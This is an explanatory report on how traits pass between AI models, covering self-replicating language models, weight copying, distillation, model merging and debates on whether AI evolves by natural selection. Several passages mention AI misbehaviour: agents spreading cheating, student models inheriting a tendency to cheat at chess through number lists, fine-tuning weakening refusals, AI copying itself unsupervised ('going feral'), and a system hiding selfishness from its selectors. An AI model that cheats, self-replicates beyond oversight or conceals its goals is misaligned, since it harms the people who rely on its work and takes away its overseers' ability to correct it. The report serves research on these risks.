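In the game lineage, selection acted only on how well the agent caught small falling blocks and avoided large ones. A random table gets about 47 percent of trials right, and the best table that does not use memory gets 77.5 percent. The lineage reached a perfect score at step 107.

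Very accurate copying would have slowed this down by producing too few new tables. Hintze therefore trained each model on versions of the genome in which only the table's letters varied. The models' predictions became uncertain for the table but stayed confident for the rest. An offspring's table differed from its parent's in about 4 letters, while 16 of 20 offspring were identical to the parent everywhere else. Hintze compares this to stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often in some disease-causing bacteria.

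The same search without a language model improved the table about as fast. The experiment shows that a language model can carry an evolving trait, but provides no evidence that it helps the trait evolve. Meanwhile, other parts of the genome drifted. One mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, which had no effect on selection in this lineage. Another stopped the mechanism that varied the table from producing three of the table's twelve letters.

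### Copying a fact and knowing it

The third lineage carried 100 facts, each written as a question and its answer, such as the capital of France. A model trained only on its genome reproduced all 100 lines perfectly but couldn't answer any of the questions when Hintze asked them separately. After more training on each question by itself, it answered all 100. For the next 300 steps, selection did not depend on this knowledge, and 26 of the lines mutated, mostly in the question. The last model answered 84 questions.

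The initial failure probably occurred because a model can memorize a text by learning which character belongs at each position. The models in the story lineage eventually lost their attention layer, the part of the network that relates characters to one another, and could still copy the whole genome. A model that works this way produces "Paris" when it reaches the right place in the text, but it has learned nothing that would help it answer a question asked elsewhere.

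Larger models can fail in a similar way. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on invented biographies of 100,000 people. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, differently worded and ordered, they answered 96.6 percent correctly.

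To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the models' internal activity. When a model had trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the person's employer only 2 percent of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. When a model had trained on varied biographies, accuracy was nearly 100 percent as soon as the model had read the person's name. Models trained on one biography per person had tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person.

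The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the models answered 86.6 percent of questions about the others, even when the training text had only one biography per person. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compared the two schedules and found that models stored the facts under both but differed in how well they could retrieve them. A model that can recite a text may therefore still be unable to use its contents.

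### When the weights are the genome

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. The parent still generates a text, but the child inherits the parent's weights, not the text. The text is a program that copies the weights with small random changes, and it also contains a table for the block-catching game. An error in generating the text can harm that model or its child, but only changes to the weights pass to later generations.

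Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The first model got half of the game's trials right. The table shows how much the surviving populations had improved by the end, and the highest accuracy any population reached at any point.

| Average number of weights changed per child | Mean final accuracy | Best population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 57% | 65% |
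| 0.32 | 59% | 73% |
| 0.11 | 60% | 77% |
| 0.03 | 57% | 68% |

No population came close to the perfect table that the game lineage had found in 107 steps. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out, and 12 did at the next highest. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up faster than selection can remove them. The program took up 1,430 of the text's 2,030 characters, so a mutation that changed the text usually damaged the ability to reproduce instead of altering the table. The game lineage had avoided this problem by varying only the table.

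Another 12 populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the same two-character change to the text arose independently and switched off the step that altered the weights, so every child after that was an exact copy of its parent. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero in 80 further populations, all 80 died out.

### Does perfect copying end evolution?

Hintze argues that language models face this problem in general. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favors parents that make fewer of them. In living things, the mutation rate can fall only so far, partly because accurate copying takes resources. Computers can copy a weight file perfectly with almost no resources, so a lineage that copies its own weights can reduce its mutation rate to zero. Without new variation, it stops evolving. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021)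 had already noted that programs which copy themselves exactly can't evolve, and so added mutations.

However, selection can continue for a time under exact copying. If one of two slightly different weight files is copied 10 percent more often per generation than the other, its share rises from 1 to 99 percent in about 96 generations without any mutation. By then, selection has almost no variation left to act on.

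Good evidence suggests that selection can push mutation rates too low for long-term adaptation, depending on the circumstances. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested this with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete in a simulated world. Populations adapted best in the long run with about 4.6 mutations per copy, but when the rate could evolve, it fell far below that. In all 50 direct competitions, organisms that never mutated took fewer than 40 generations to drive out otherwise identical ones with the best long-run rate.

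The result changed when Clune and colleagues simplified the environment. Mutation rates evolved to near the best value unless a wide range of worse forms separated one good form from the next, in which case they fell too low. Harmful mutations then hurt a lineage in every generation, while a useful one takes a long time to appear.

The same balance may explain why some of Hintze's populations stopped mutating. If mutations kill 10 percent of a parent's children, a parent whose children don't mutate will have about 11 percent more surviving children. In the weights-as-genome experiment, each extra trial that a model handled correctly raised its fitness by 20 percent. A lineage that kept mutating and finding improvements could have outgrown one that had stopped mutating, but the best scores mostly came early and further improvements were rare.

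Other self-copying networks have kept mutating. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024), each network learned both to copy a string of 100 bits that encoded its design and to recognize handwritten digits. The average number of errors per copy fell 175-fold over 6,000 generations, to 0.04. Each network had to divide its training between the two tasks, so more accurate copying tended to reduce digit accuracy somewhat. Conversely, one mutation raised digit accuracy from 93 to 96 percent but increased errors from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy.

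In *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025), each child network starts as an exact copy of its parent, and the parent then computes random changes to the copy. A network can make these changes very small, but the system always adds a little more noise, so mutation cannot stop. The networks also produced controllers for a cart that had to balance a pole. At generation 600 the researchers swapped the controls for left and right, and at generation 1,000 they swapped them back.

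In all ten runs, the best networks regained a perfect score after both swaps, which none of five other evolutionary algorithms did consistently. Differences between the networks increased soon after each swap. The networks were not language models, but they show that networks can inherit nearly exact copies of their parents' weights and still adapt. Exact copying probably helped because it didn't depend on anything the network computed, so a mutation couldn't destroy the ability to copy, as one could in Hintze's populations.

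Copying can also be stable if the original network is an attractor, meaning that slightly altered versions of it still produce children close to the original. Pedersen and colleagues describe an early network that predicted its own weights but lost its other abilities after some generations because its copies were imperfect. Randazzo and colleagues later trained networks to be attractors. This protects the ability to reproduce but removes the small changes that selection would need.

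Hintze's argument therefore applies to lineages that vary only through their own copying and can make that copying perfect. Weight files on Hugging Face don't fit this description, because people alter the copies by fine-tuning and merging.

### Teaching a child from its parent's own text

The tiny models had learned little besides their genomes. To test whether a model could also pass on general knowledge, Hintze fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an Alibaba language model with 0.6 billion weights, to recite a genome of 14,258 characters. This parent then generated a large body of text without being given a topic. The child had the same design but started with random weights, and it learned to match the parent's probabilities for each next token of that text. At regular intervals, it also trained on the genome itself.

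After a child had trained on about 2 billion tokens, 11 of 16 genomes that it wrote were exact copies and 13 worked. General abilities came through much less well. Hintze scored these on seven standard tests by the share of the parent's margin over guessing that the child reached:

recovery = (child's score − chance)/(parent's score − chance)

If guessing scores 25 percent, the parent 65 and the child 45, recovery is 0.5. The child's recovery averaged 0.36 over the seven tests. It was 0.78 on science questions that came with a supporting paragraph, but only 0.12 on working out what a pronoun refers to.

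| Test | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered, out of 100 | 79 | 28 |
| Easy programming attempts passed | 81% | 39% |
| Medium programming attempts passed | 64% | 14% |
| Hard programming attempts passed | 34% | 0% |

The genome is one short text with a single correct wording, and according to the published settings, the child trained on it at least 280 times, often enough to memorize it. The parent's knowledge came from 36 trillion tokens of training text, but the child could learn only from the text the parent wrote, where a fact might appear once or never. Copying the genome also requires only recitation, whereas the tests require the child to use what it has learned in new contexts.

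The child began with random weights, and it learned the rarest material least well. Its most likely next token matched the parent's 71 percent of the time in text like the parent's own, 54 to 62 percent in other ordinary text, and 42 percent in answers to factual questions. Of the factual questions that the parent could answer, the child could answer half of those on which the parent was most confident and a quarter of the others.

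The child was trained on about 2.4 billion tokens in all, so it may never have encountered some rare facts. If a fact comes up once per billion tokens of the parent's output on average, the chance that it never appears in the child's training text is roughly e^(−2.4), or 9 percent. At once per 10 billion tokens, the chance is roughly e^(−0.24), or 79 percent. Training the child to match the parent's full probabilities gives it some information about words that the parent didn't choose, but only in contexts that appeared in the text.

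The child may also have had too little training. Training a model of the same design on the same amount of ordinary text would show how much of the shortfall comes from learning from a parent. Hintze tried to estimate the effect of more training by fitting curves to the results of children trained on different amounts of text. The best curve for recovery levels off at 0.41, but a straight line fits about as well. The fit for factual questions predicts 76 correct answers after 100 billion tokens, nearly as many as the parent's 79. Both predictions extend far beyond the data, so it is unknown whether the child would eventually catch up.

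Hintze expects each generation to lose more knowledge, as chains of learners drift toward what they find easy. The experiment covers only one generation in detail. A genome written by one of the children was used to train a grandchild, but on only 100 million tokens, and the grandchild couldn't write a working genome. A child of the original parent with equally little training couldn't either, so the failure doesn't show that the second generation lost more knowledge than the first.

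Evolution by teaching is impractical for now because training takes too long. Training one child on 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented data-center chip. Training a population of 100 children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

### Copying the weights and then fine-tuning

The remaining mode combines an exact copy of the weights with a non-random change. A parent would pass on its weights and a body of training text that varies from child to child, and each child would be fine-tuned on its own version. Each child would start with everything its parent knew instead of having to relearn it from samples. Hintze named this mode "Lamarckian self-modification", after the idea that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, but did not test it.

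Some experiments have included parts of this process. In Gilestro's merging study, the lineages fine-tuned copies of their parents' adapters, but the experimenter chose the training examples, which the lineages neither inherited nor altered. Hintze cites other systems in which models write their own fine-tuning data or populations of models mutate through fine-tuning, but knows of none in which the training text itself is inherited, varied and selected.

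Fine-tuning would probably avoid the meltdown seen with random changes to weights, because training moves the weights in a direction that fits the examples. It could still weaken some traits, such as refusal of harmful requests. It also would not remove the pressure toward perfect copying. If most changes to the training text made children worse, selection would favor parents that passed the text on unchanged or skipped the fine-tuning.

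## Which traits travel by which route, and whether the result is Darwinian

Hintze's five modes of reproduction differ in what a child inherits and where errors enter. The table compares all nine cases on these two points. It also gives the result of the test for inheritance, which is whether an arbitrary detail of the source appears in the receiver.

| Case | Carrier | Identical to the source's? | What turns it into behavior | Does an arbitrary detail survive? | Where variation enters |
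|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model families | Weight file | Yes, until someone fine-tunes or rounds it | Running the network | Yes, through a second round of training | Fine-tuning and rounding |
| Merged models | Several parents' weight files | No, a formula mixes exact copies | Running the merged network | Often not, if the parents' conventions conflict | Choice of parents and recipe |
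| Persona file | Text in the prompt | Yes, unless software cuts it or an agent edits it | A model reading the text | Not tested | The model that reads it, and edits |
| Instruction files | Text in a software project | Mostly within a project, seldom between projects | An agent loading the file | Yes, agents usually follow planted conventions | Edits by people and agents |
| Agent code and datasets | Program or training text | Code yes, apart from edited lines; datasets in part | Running the program, or training on the text | Probably for data, as with the goblins; not tested for code | Code edits, new answers, random starting weights |
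| Claude training document | Training text | Nearly, when recited; number of errors unknown | Training on the text | Yes, a staff nickname | Anthropic's revisions and errors in recall |
| Number sequences | Lists of numbers | Yes, but the lists never mention the trait | Training on the lists | Yes, if teacher and student are similar | The student's weights and the training method |
| Chains of models | Text that each model rewrites | No | Reading the text | Mostly not, after 100 steps | Every rewriting |
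| Self-replicating models | Genome text or weights | Often, and more often after selection | Training a new network, or running altered weights | Yes, a misspelling passed to all 20 offspring | Sampling errors and random changes to weights |

A perfect copy of the carrier doesn't guarantee the same behavior. Kang and colleagues gave three models the same persona file, and it clearly raised rule-following in only one. Traits can also pass through data that shows no sign of them. For example, a student model trained on lists of numbers can come to favor owls.

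Details last longest when every receiver works from the original, as with a persona file, or memorizes its parent's text, as in Hintze's genomes. In the telephone chains, where each model rewrote the previous model's version, most of a deliberately introduced difference in certainty disappeared.

### The best route for each trait

The next table sorts the evidence by trait. The experiments used different measures, so the entries don't give an exact ranking.

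| Trait | Copied weights, then fine-tuned | Merging | Text in the prompt | Agent code | Training on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Complete in the copy; hard to detect after training on another task | Good if the skills are compatible | Varies by model | Large gains with some models, almost none with others | Partial |
| Knowledge | Complete in the copy; later loss not measured | Little change on one test | 85 to 99 percent from fixed records, 34 to 48 percent from notes | No evidence | Partial for facts, nearly word for word for repeated text |
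| Persona | No evidence | No evidence | Clear effect on one model of three | No evidence | Learned, but not always applied to the model itself |
| Safety behavior | Complete in the copy; fine-tuning often weakens it | Can weaken or disappear | No separate evidence | No evidence | Strong when examples give reasons |
| Arbitrary quirks | Survived a second round of training | Poor if the parents conflict | Agents usually followed planted conventions | No evidence | Strong between similar models, usually weak otherwise |

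Copying the weights is the best route for skills and knowledge, because the child starts with everything its parent had. In Hintze's work, a child that was taught rather than copied recovered only about a third of its parent's margin over guessing. For a small set of facts, a memory file with fixed fields works well and needs no training.

Personas are usually passed on by prompt, but there is little evidence that this works across models. The persona in Kang and colleagues' test consisted of little except rule-following, so the result could equally go in the row for safety behavior. None of these experiments gave a full persona to one model both by prompt and by training. The owl experiment comes closest, since the teacher got its preference from one sentence in its prompt and training then put that preference into the student's weights, where it lasted.

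Training on replies that explain their reasons has the best record for instilling safety behavior, but later fine-tuning can weaken that behavior. In Ogawa and colleagues' small families of models, however, traces of arbitrary training examples survived further training. A descendant can therefore show clear signs of its ancestry and still lack its ancestor's safeguards.

### Four meanings of "Darwinian"

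Whether any of this is Darwinian evolution depends partly on the definition. Claidière and colleagues distinguish four, each narrower than the one before:

- *Populational*: the system consists of fairly independent items of different types, whose shares can change.
- *Evolutionary*: the shares at one time largely explain the shares at a later time.
- *Selectional*: the items also reproduce, with variation, heritability and differences in fitness.
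- *Replicative*: copying is what makes the differences heritable.

They call all four Darwinian, in different senses. The archive of programs in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) fits the narrowest sense, because each child's code is a copy of its parent's apart from the edited lines. A set of telephone chains evolves without selection, because each text has exactly one successor and so no text can leave more descendants than another.

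### Do whole models form a Darwinian population?

A formal argument that they can comes from Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*. In this account the organism is a finished model, and a training run corresponds to the organism's development, not to evolution. The inherited trait is the model's *encoding*, meaning which states of the world its predictions tell apart. Models form a Darwinian population of encodings if four conditions hold over some period:

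1. Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, tokenizer, training recipe or dataset.
2. Lineages differ in their encodings because of inherited changes.
3. The better a lineage performs in use, the more likely developers are to keep it, copy it or train new models from it.
4. Performance means that of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

Repeated evolutionary merging fits these conditions best. In Abrantes and colleagues' method, merged models that score well become parents in turn. Akiba and colleagues' search doesn't qualify, because its parent models never changed. Hintze's populations, which treat weights as the genome, qualify if success in a simple game counts as performance in use.

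Model families on Hugging Face clearly have inheritance and variation, but nobody has shown that better models leave more descendants. The clearest known influence on whether a model has descendants is its file format, since developers seldom build on quantized copies even when those behave much like the originals. The owl experiment has inheritance without selection. Persona files, instruction files, telephone chains and the DGM don't produce new trained models, so the conditions don't apply to them, although the DGM's programs meet close equivalents of them.

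The condition on inheritance is too loose, because a model could meet it by taking only its tokenizer from a predecessor. Its encoding might then be no closer to that predecessor's than to any other model's. Even a shared dataset doesn't guarantee similar behavior, since PolyPythias models trained on the same text reached similar scores but agreed only moderately on individual answers.

Dalla Riva gives stricter conditions under which standard equations for evolving populations would apply. Among other things, a model's success must not depend on which rivals exist, and offspring must inherit the encoding itself, changed only by mutation. The method of Abrantes and colleagues deliberately violates the condition about rivals, because its models earn more credit for solving what few others solve. Dalla Riva considers the conditions more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than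 for commercial markets. In one such laboratory population, selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently.

### Do agents evolve by natural selection?

Vallinder and Hughes similarly argue that agents vary because their base models and prompts differ, and that traits pass from earlier models to later ones or between agents through text. In their view, selection follows because users and companies will favor agents that do their tasks well.

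The cases support the first two points, but the third is a prediction. In the donor game, selection occurred because the experimenters kept the richer half of the agents. Outside such experiments, text can spread for reasons unrelated to its effect on an agent's work. For example, Claude Code's standard opening line is common in instruction files because a command inserts it.

In the donor game, every new agent read the strategies of all six survivors, so differences among the new agents couldn't come from having different parents. Selection still affected which strategies they read.

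Vallinder and Hughes accept that cultural traits can come from any member of a population. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, a trait learned from non-parents can spread even if it lowers the fitness of those who have it. In Vaid's teams, cheating spread within a few rounds without any agent reproducing.

### Is copying a file a birth?

Natural selection requires reproduction, and an argument from botany suggests that copying a file is growth, not reproduction. Dandelions can produce seeds without sex, and the offspring are genetically almost identical to the parent. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended from one fertilization are parts of a single scattered individual, "a very large tree with no investment in trunk". By the same reasoning, a million downloads of a weight file would be parts of one large model, and only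 altering the weights would produce a new one.

Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, rejects this reasoning because it fails for bacteria. By that reasoning, a bacterium that divided without mutating would only be growing, and if one strain outgrew another because it tolerated a poison, that would not count as selection, although it is a textbook example. Exact copies are still separate things that can be counted, and evolution depends on those counts. An unaltered copy of a weight file can therefore be an offspring.

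Not every copy is worth counting, however. A company may load one file onto hundreds of servers and later delete those copies without deriving anything from them. They resemble the cells of a body. Godfrey-Smith (2018) points out in *Individuals* that a cell's advantage over its neighbors has little lasting effect unless the cell belongs to the germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The stored file that developers fine-tune is the nearest thing to a germ line. Two models' reproductive success could therefore rank differently depending on whether one counts running copies or derivatives.

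Godfrey-Smith also distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis, in which each individual has at most one successor. Individuals can then differ in fitness only if the population keeps shrinking. Instruction files mostly change this way, because a new version of AGENTS.md replaces the old one in its project. Rules can persist in the file for years without the file reproducing. Moving a persona file to a new model isn't reproduction either, unless the old agent keeps running.

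Training an existing model on another's output is less clearly reproduction. Godfrey-Smith discusses prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins of the same kind misfold too. A prion changes the shape of a protein that already exists, so this looks more like transformation than reproduction. In the owl experiment, likewise, the student already existed and the teacher gave it one new feature. Hintze's taught child is a better candidate for an offspring because it started from random weights and its parent supplied both its genome and its training text.

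Some of Vaid's cheating agents may have received even less from their teammates. Claidière and colleagues mention contagious laughter, where one person's behavior triggers something others could already do. An agent that wrote its own cheat after reading that a teammate's cheat had been accepted may be a similar case.

### Reproduction with outside machinery

A weight file can't copy itself. It needs a computer, software and usually a person who wants the copy. Godfrey-Smith calls such things *scaffolded reproducers*. Prompts and agent programs are scaffolded too, as are viruses and genes. A virus needs a cell to copy its genetic material and build its protein coat, and genes also depend on cells to be copied. A cell is a simple reproducer because it contains its own machinery for reproduction, although it still needs suitable surroundings.

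Something that needs outside machinery to reproduce can still evolve in a Darwinian way. Retroviruses such as HIV evolve rapidly, and Godfrey-Smith counts them among the paradigm cases, although the infected cell makes every part of each new virus particle. Like a copied file, the new particle inherits its parent's form but none of its matter.

Hintze answers the objection by pointing out that no known organism reproduces without help. Humans need a mate and certain amino acids from food. In the genome experiments, the surrounding software applied the same rules to every model and never inspected a genome. Hintze compares the software's role to that of physics and chemistry in a cell.

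Developers on Hugging Face choose which models to copy and do so for a purpose, whereas a cell copies a virus without foreseeing the result. A model's dependence on outside machinery for copying therefore matters mainly because it gives people control over the model's reproduction.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich base their argument in *The Selfish Machine?* on that control. They respond to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish, power-seeking behavior. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection. Dog breeding meets the same minimal conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from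 breeding.

Boudry and Friederich consider a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, a common criterion in biology. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. The programs in the DGM and the models in evolutionary merging are domesticated, because researchers choose the tests used to select parents. Model families on Hugging Face are also domesticated, although there the parents are chosen by thousands of people with different aims.

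Hintze's genome population comes closest to being an exception, because nobody scored its models. In an earlier version, models that barely trained took over and the population died out. This gives limited support to the warning by Boudry and Friederich, and by Hendrycks, that AI systems could become dangerous if they "go feral" and copy themselves without supervision. It shows that unsupervised selection can favor a harmful trait, but the trait was wasteful reproduction in tiny models, not a drive for power.

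In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls it strange that discussions of AI risk neglect Darwinian selection, which he considers a proven way of producing selfish creatures in any medium. He and Hendrycks therefore agree that software can evolve but disagree about who does the selecting.

Domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Market competition might also push developers toward traits that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made aviation safer where customers and regulators demanded safety, but they concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand.

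People can also control reproduction without controlling every trait. Darwin distinguished methodical breeding from unconscious selection, in which people favor certain animals without intending the long-run result. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" style resembles unconscious selection because it favored replies that mentioned goblins, which nobody wanted. This selection acted on replies during training, not on whole models. Breeders have had similar surprises, as when new potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

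A more serious objection is that a capable system could recognize what its selectors want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so the hiding cannot explain how the selfishness arose. Developers would also have to miss the trait over many generations for selection to build it up gradually.

Their answer counts against the claim that natural selection would create the selfishness. It is less reassuring about a trait that arises in some other way and then passes on unnoticed. Dubiński and colleagues' student models, for example, picked up a tendency to cheat at chess from lists of numbers that showed a developer no visible sign of it.

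### Directed variation, attraction and chance

Designers influence variation as well as selection. In the DGM, for example, each proposed change responds to a failed task. The minimal conditions for natural selection don't require variation to be random, but directed changes make it harder to tell how much of an improvement is due to selection.

A standard identity called Price's equation, which Dalla Riva also uses, splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

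change = (average of the parents, weighted by number of offspring − average of the whole parent generation) + average difference between offspring and parent

The part in brackets is selection. The rest is change during transmission, whether a designer directs it or the receiver's own tendencies cause it.

Suppose one agent solves 20 percent of a set of tasks and has one child, while another solves 40 percent and has three. Every child scores 5 points above its parent. The parents average 30, or 35 when weighted by number of children, and the children average 40. Selection accounts for the 5 points from 30 to 35, and directed change for the 5 points from 35 to 40.

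An experiment with the DGM suggests that directed change can achieve little without selection. When the system kept the latest working agent instead of choosing parents from its archive, most of the gain on SWE-bench disappeared. Many of the proposed improvements evidently didn't help. Boudry and Friederich likewise expect directed selection to matter more than directed variation.

Attraction theorists would emphasize change during transmission, and would deny that this change is selection when reconstruction drives it. The telephone chains support this view. Each text had exactly one successor, so selection contributed nothing and the whole fall in toxicity came from rewriting. In the donor game, selection and change during transmission probably both occurred.

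The two views can be combined. Dalla Riva's equations describe mutation by the chance that a parent with one encoding has offspring with another, and that chance needn't be the same in both directions. If most offspring shift toward the same encoding, whatever their parent's was, the equations include an attractor as well as selection.

Chance is a further cause of change. Gilestro considers a learner that retrains on n samples of its parent's output and reproduces whatever frequencies it finds. Rare items disappear by accident, with no selection and no preference on the learner's part. If diversity H is the probability that two randomly drawn items differ, its expected value after t generations is

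H(t) = H(0)·(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity is lost after about 138 generations. Adding real data slows the loss, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of real samples, not their share. As long as they are a small minority, m real samples per generation preserve about 2m/(2m + 1) of the real data's diversity, so one sample preserves about two thirds and ten preserve about 95 percent.

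Trained networks departed from this formula in consistent ways. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than chance alone would cause. An image generator overproduced its most common outputs and lost diversity faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. Gilestro reproduced both patterns by adding a single bias to the random sampling. In attraction theory, that bias is the learner's pull toward an attractor, and its strength can be measured separately from the effect of chance.

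### How smooth is the landscape, and who deserves the success?

The smoothness of the fitness landscape and how much success depends on an individual's own features, two more of Godfrey-Smith's parameters, help show how far selection could go. Burian, a philosopher who reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book, explains that when heredity is reliable but both are low, survival depends on circumstances and the population drifts.

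Small changes to weights often have small effects. Kaya's models kept about the same overall rate of harmful replies after their weights were rounded to 8 bits. But small changes can have large effects on a demanding trait. In Hintze's populations, where the weights served as the genome and models had to write a working program to reproduce, changing about one weight per child usually led to extinction.

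Prompts are less predictable. Moving an optimized prompt to another model reduced accuracy only slightly on average in Chlenski and colleagues' tests, but one added sentence reversed most of the agents' choices in Xu and Wu's projects. Agent code is even less predictable, since about half of the agents generated in the DGM's main run could no longer edit code.

These figures describe behavior, which affects fitness only if it influences what people copy. In evolutionary merging and the DGM it does, because test scores determine which models or programs become parents. The same program can score a couple of points higher or lower when retested, so selection between programs with scores that close is partly random. On Hugging Face, a model's license, publisher and file format may matter as much as its abilities, but nobody has measured how much each affects the number of descendants it leaves.

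A prompt's success depends even more on circumstances, because a prompt does nothing without a model. The persona that helped Gemma had no detectable effect on GLM. If an operator tests many prompts on one fixed model, the model no longer varies, so selection can act on differences between the prompts. The resulting prompt may suit only that model, as one of Alfageeh and colleagues' shortened prompts did.
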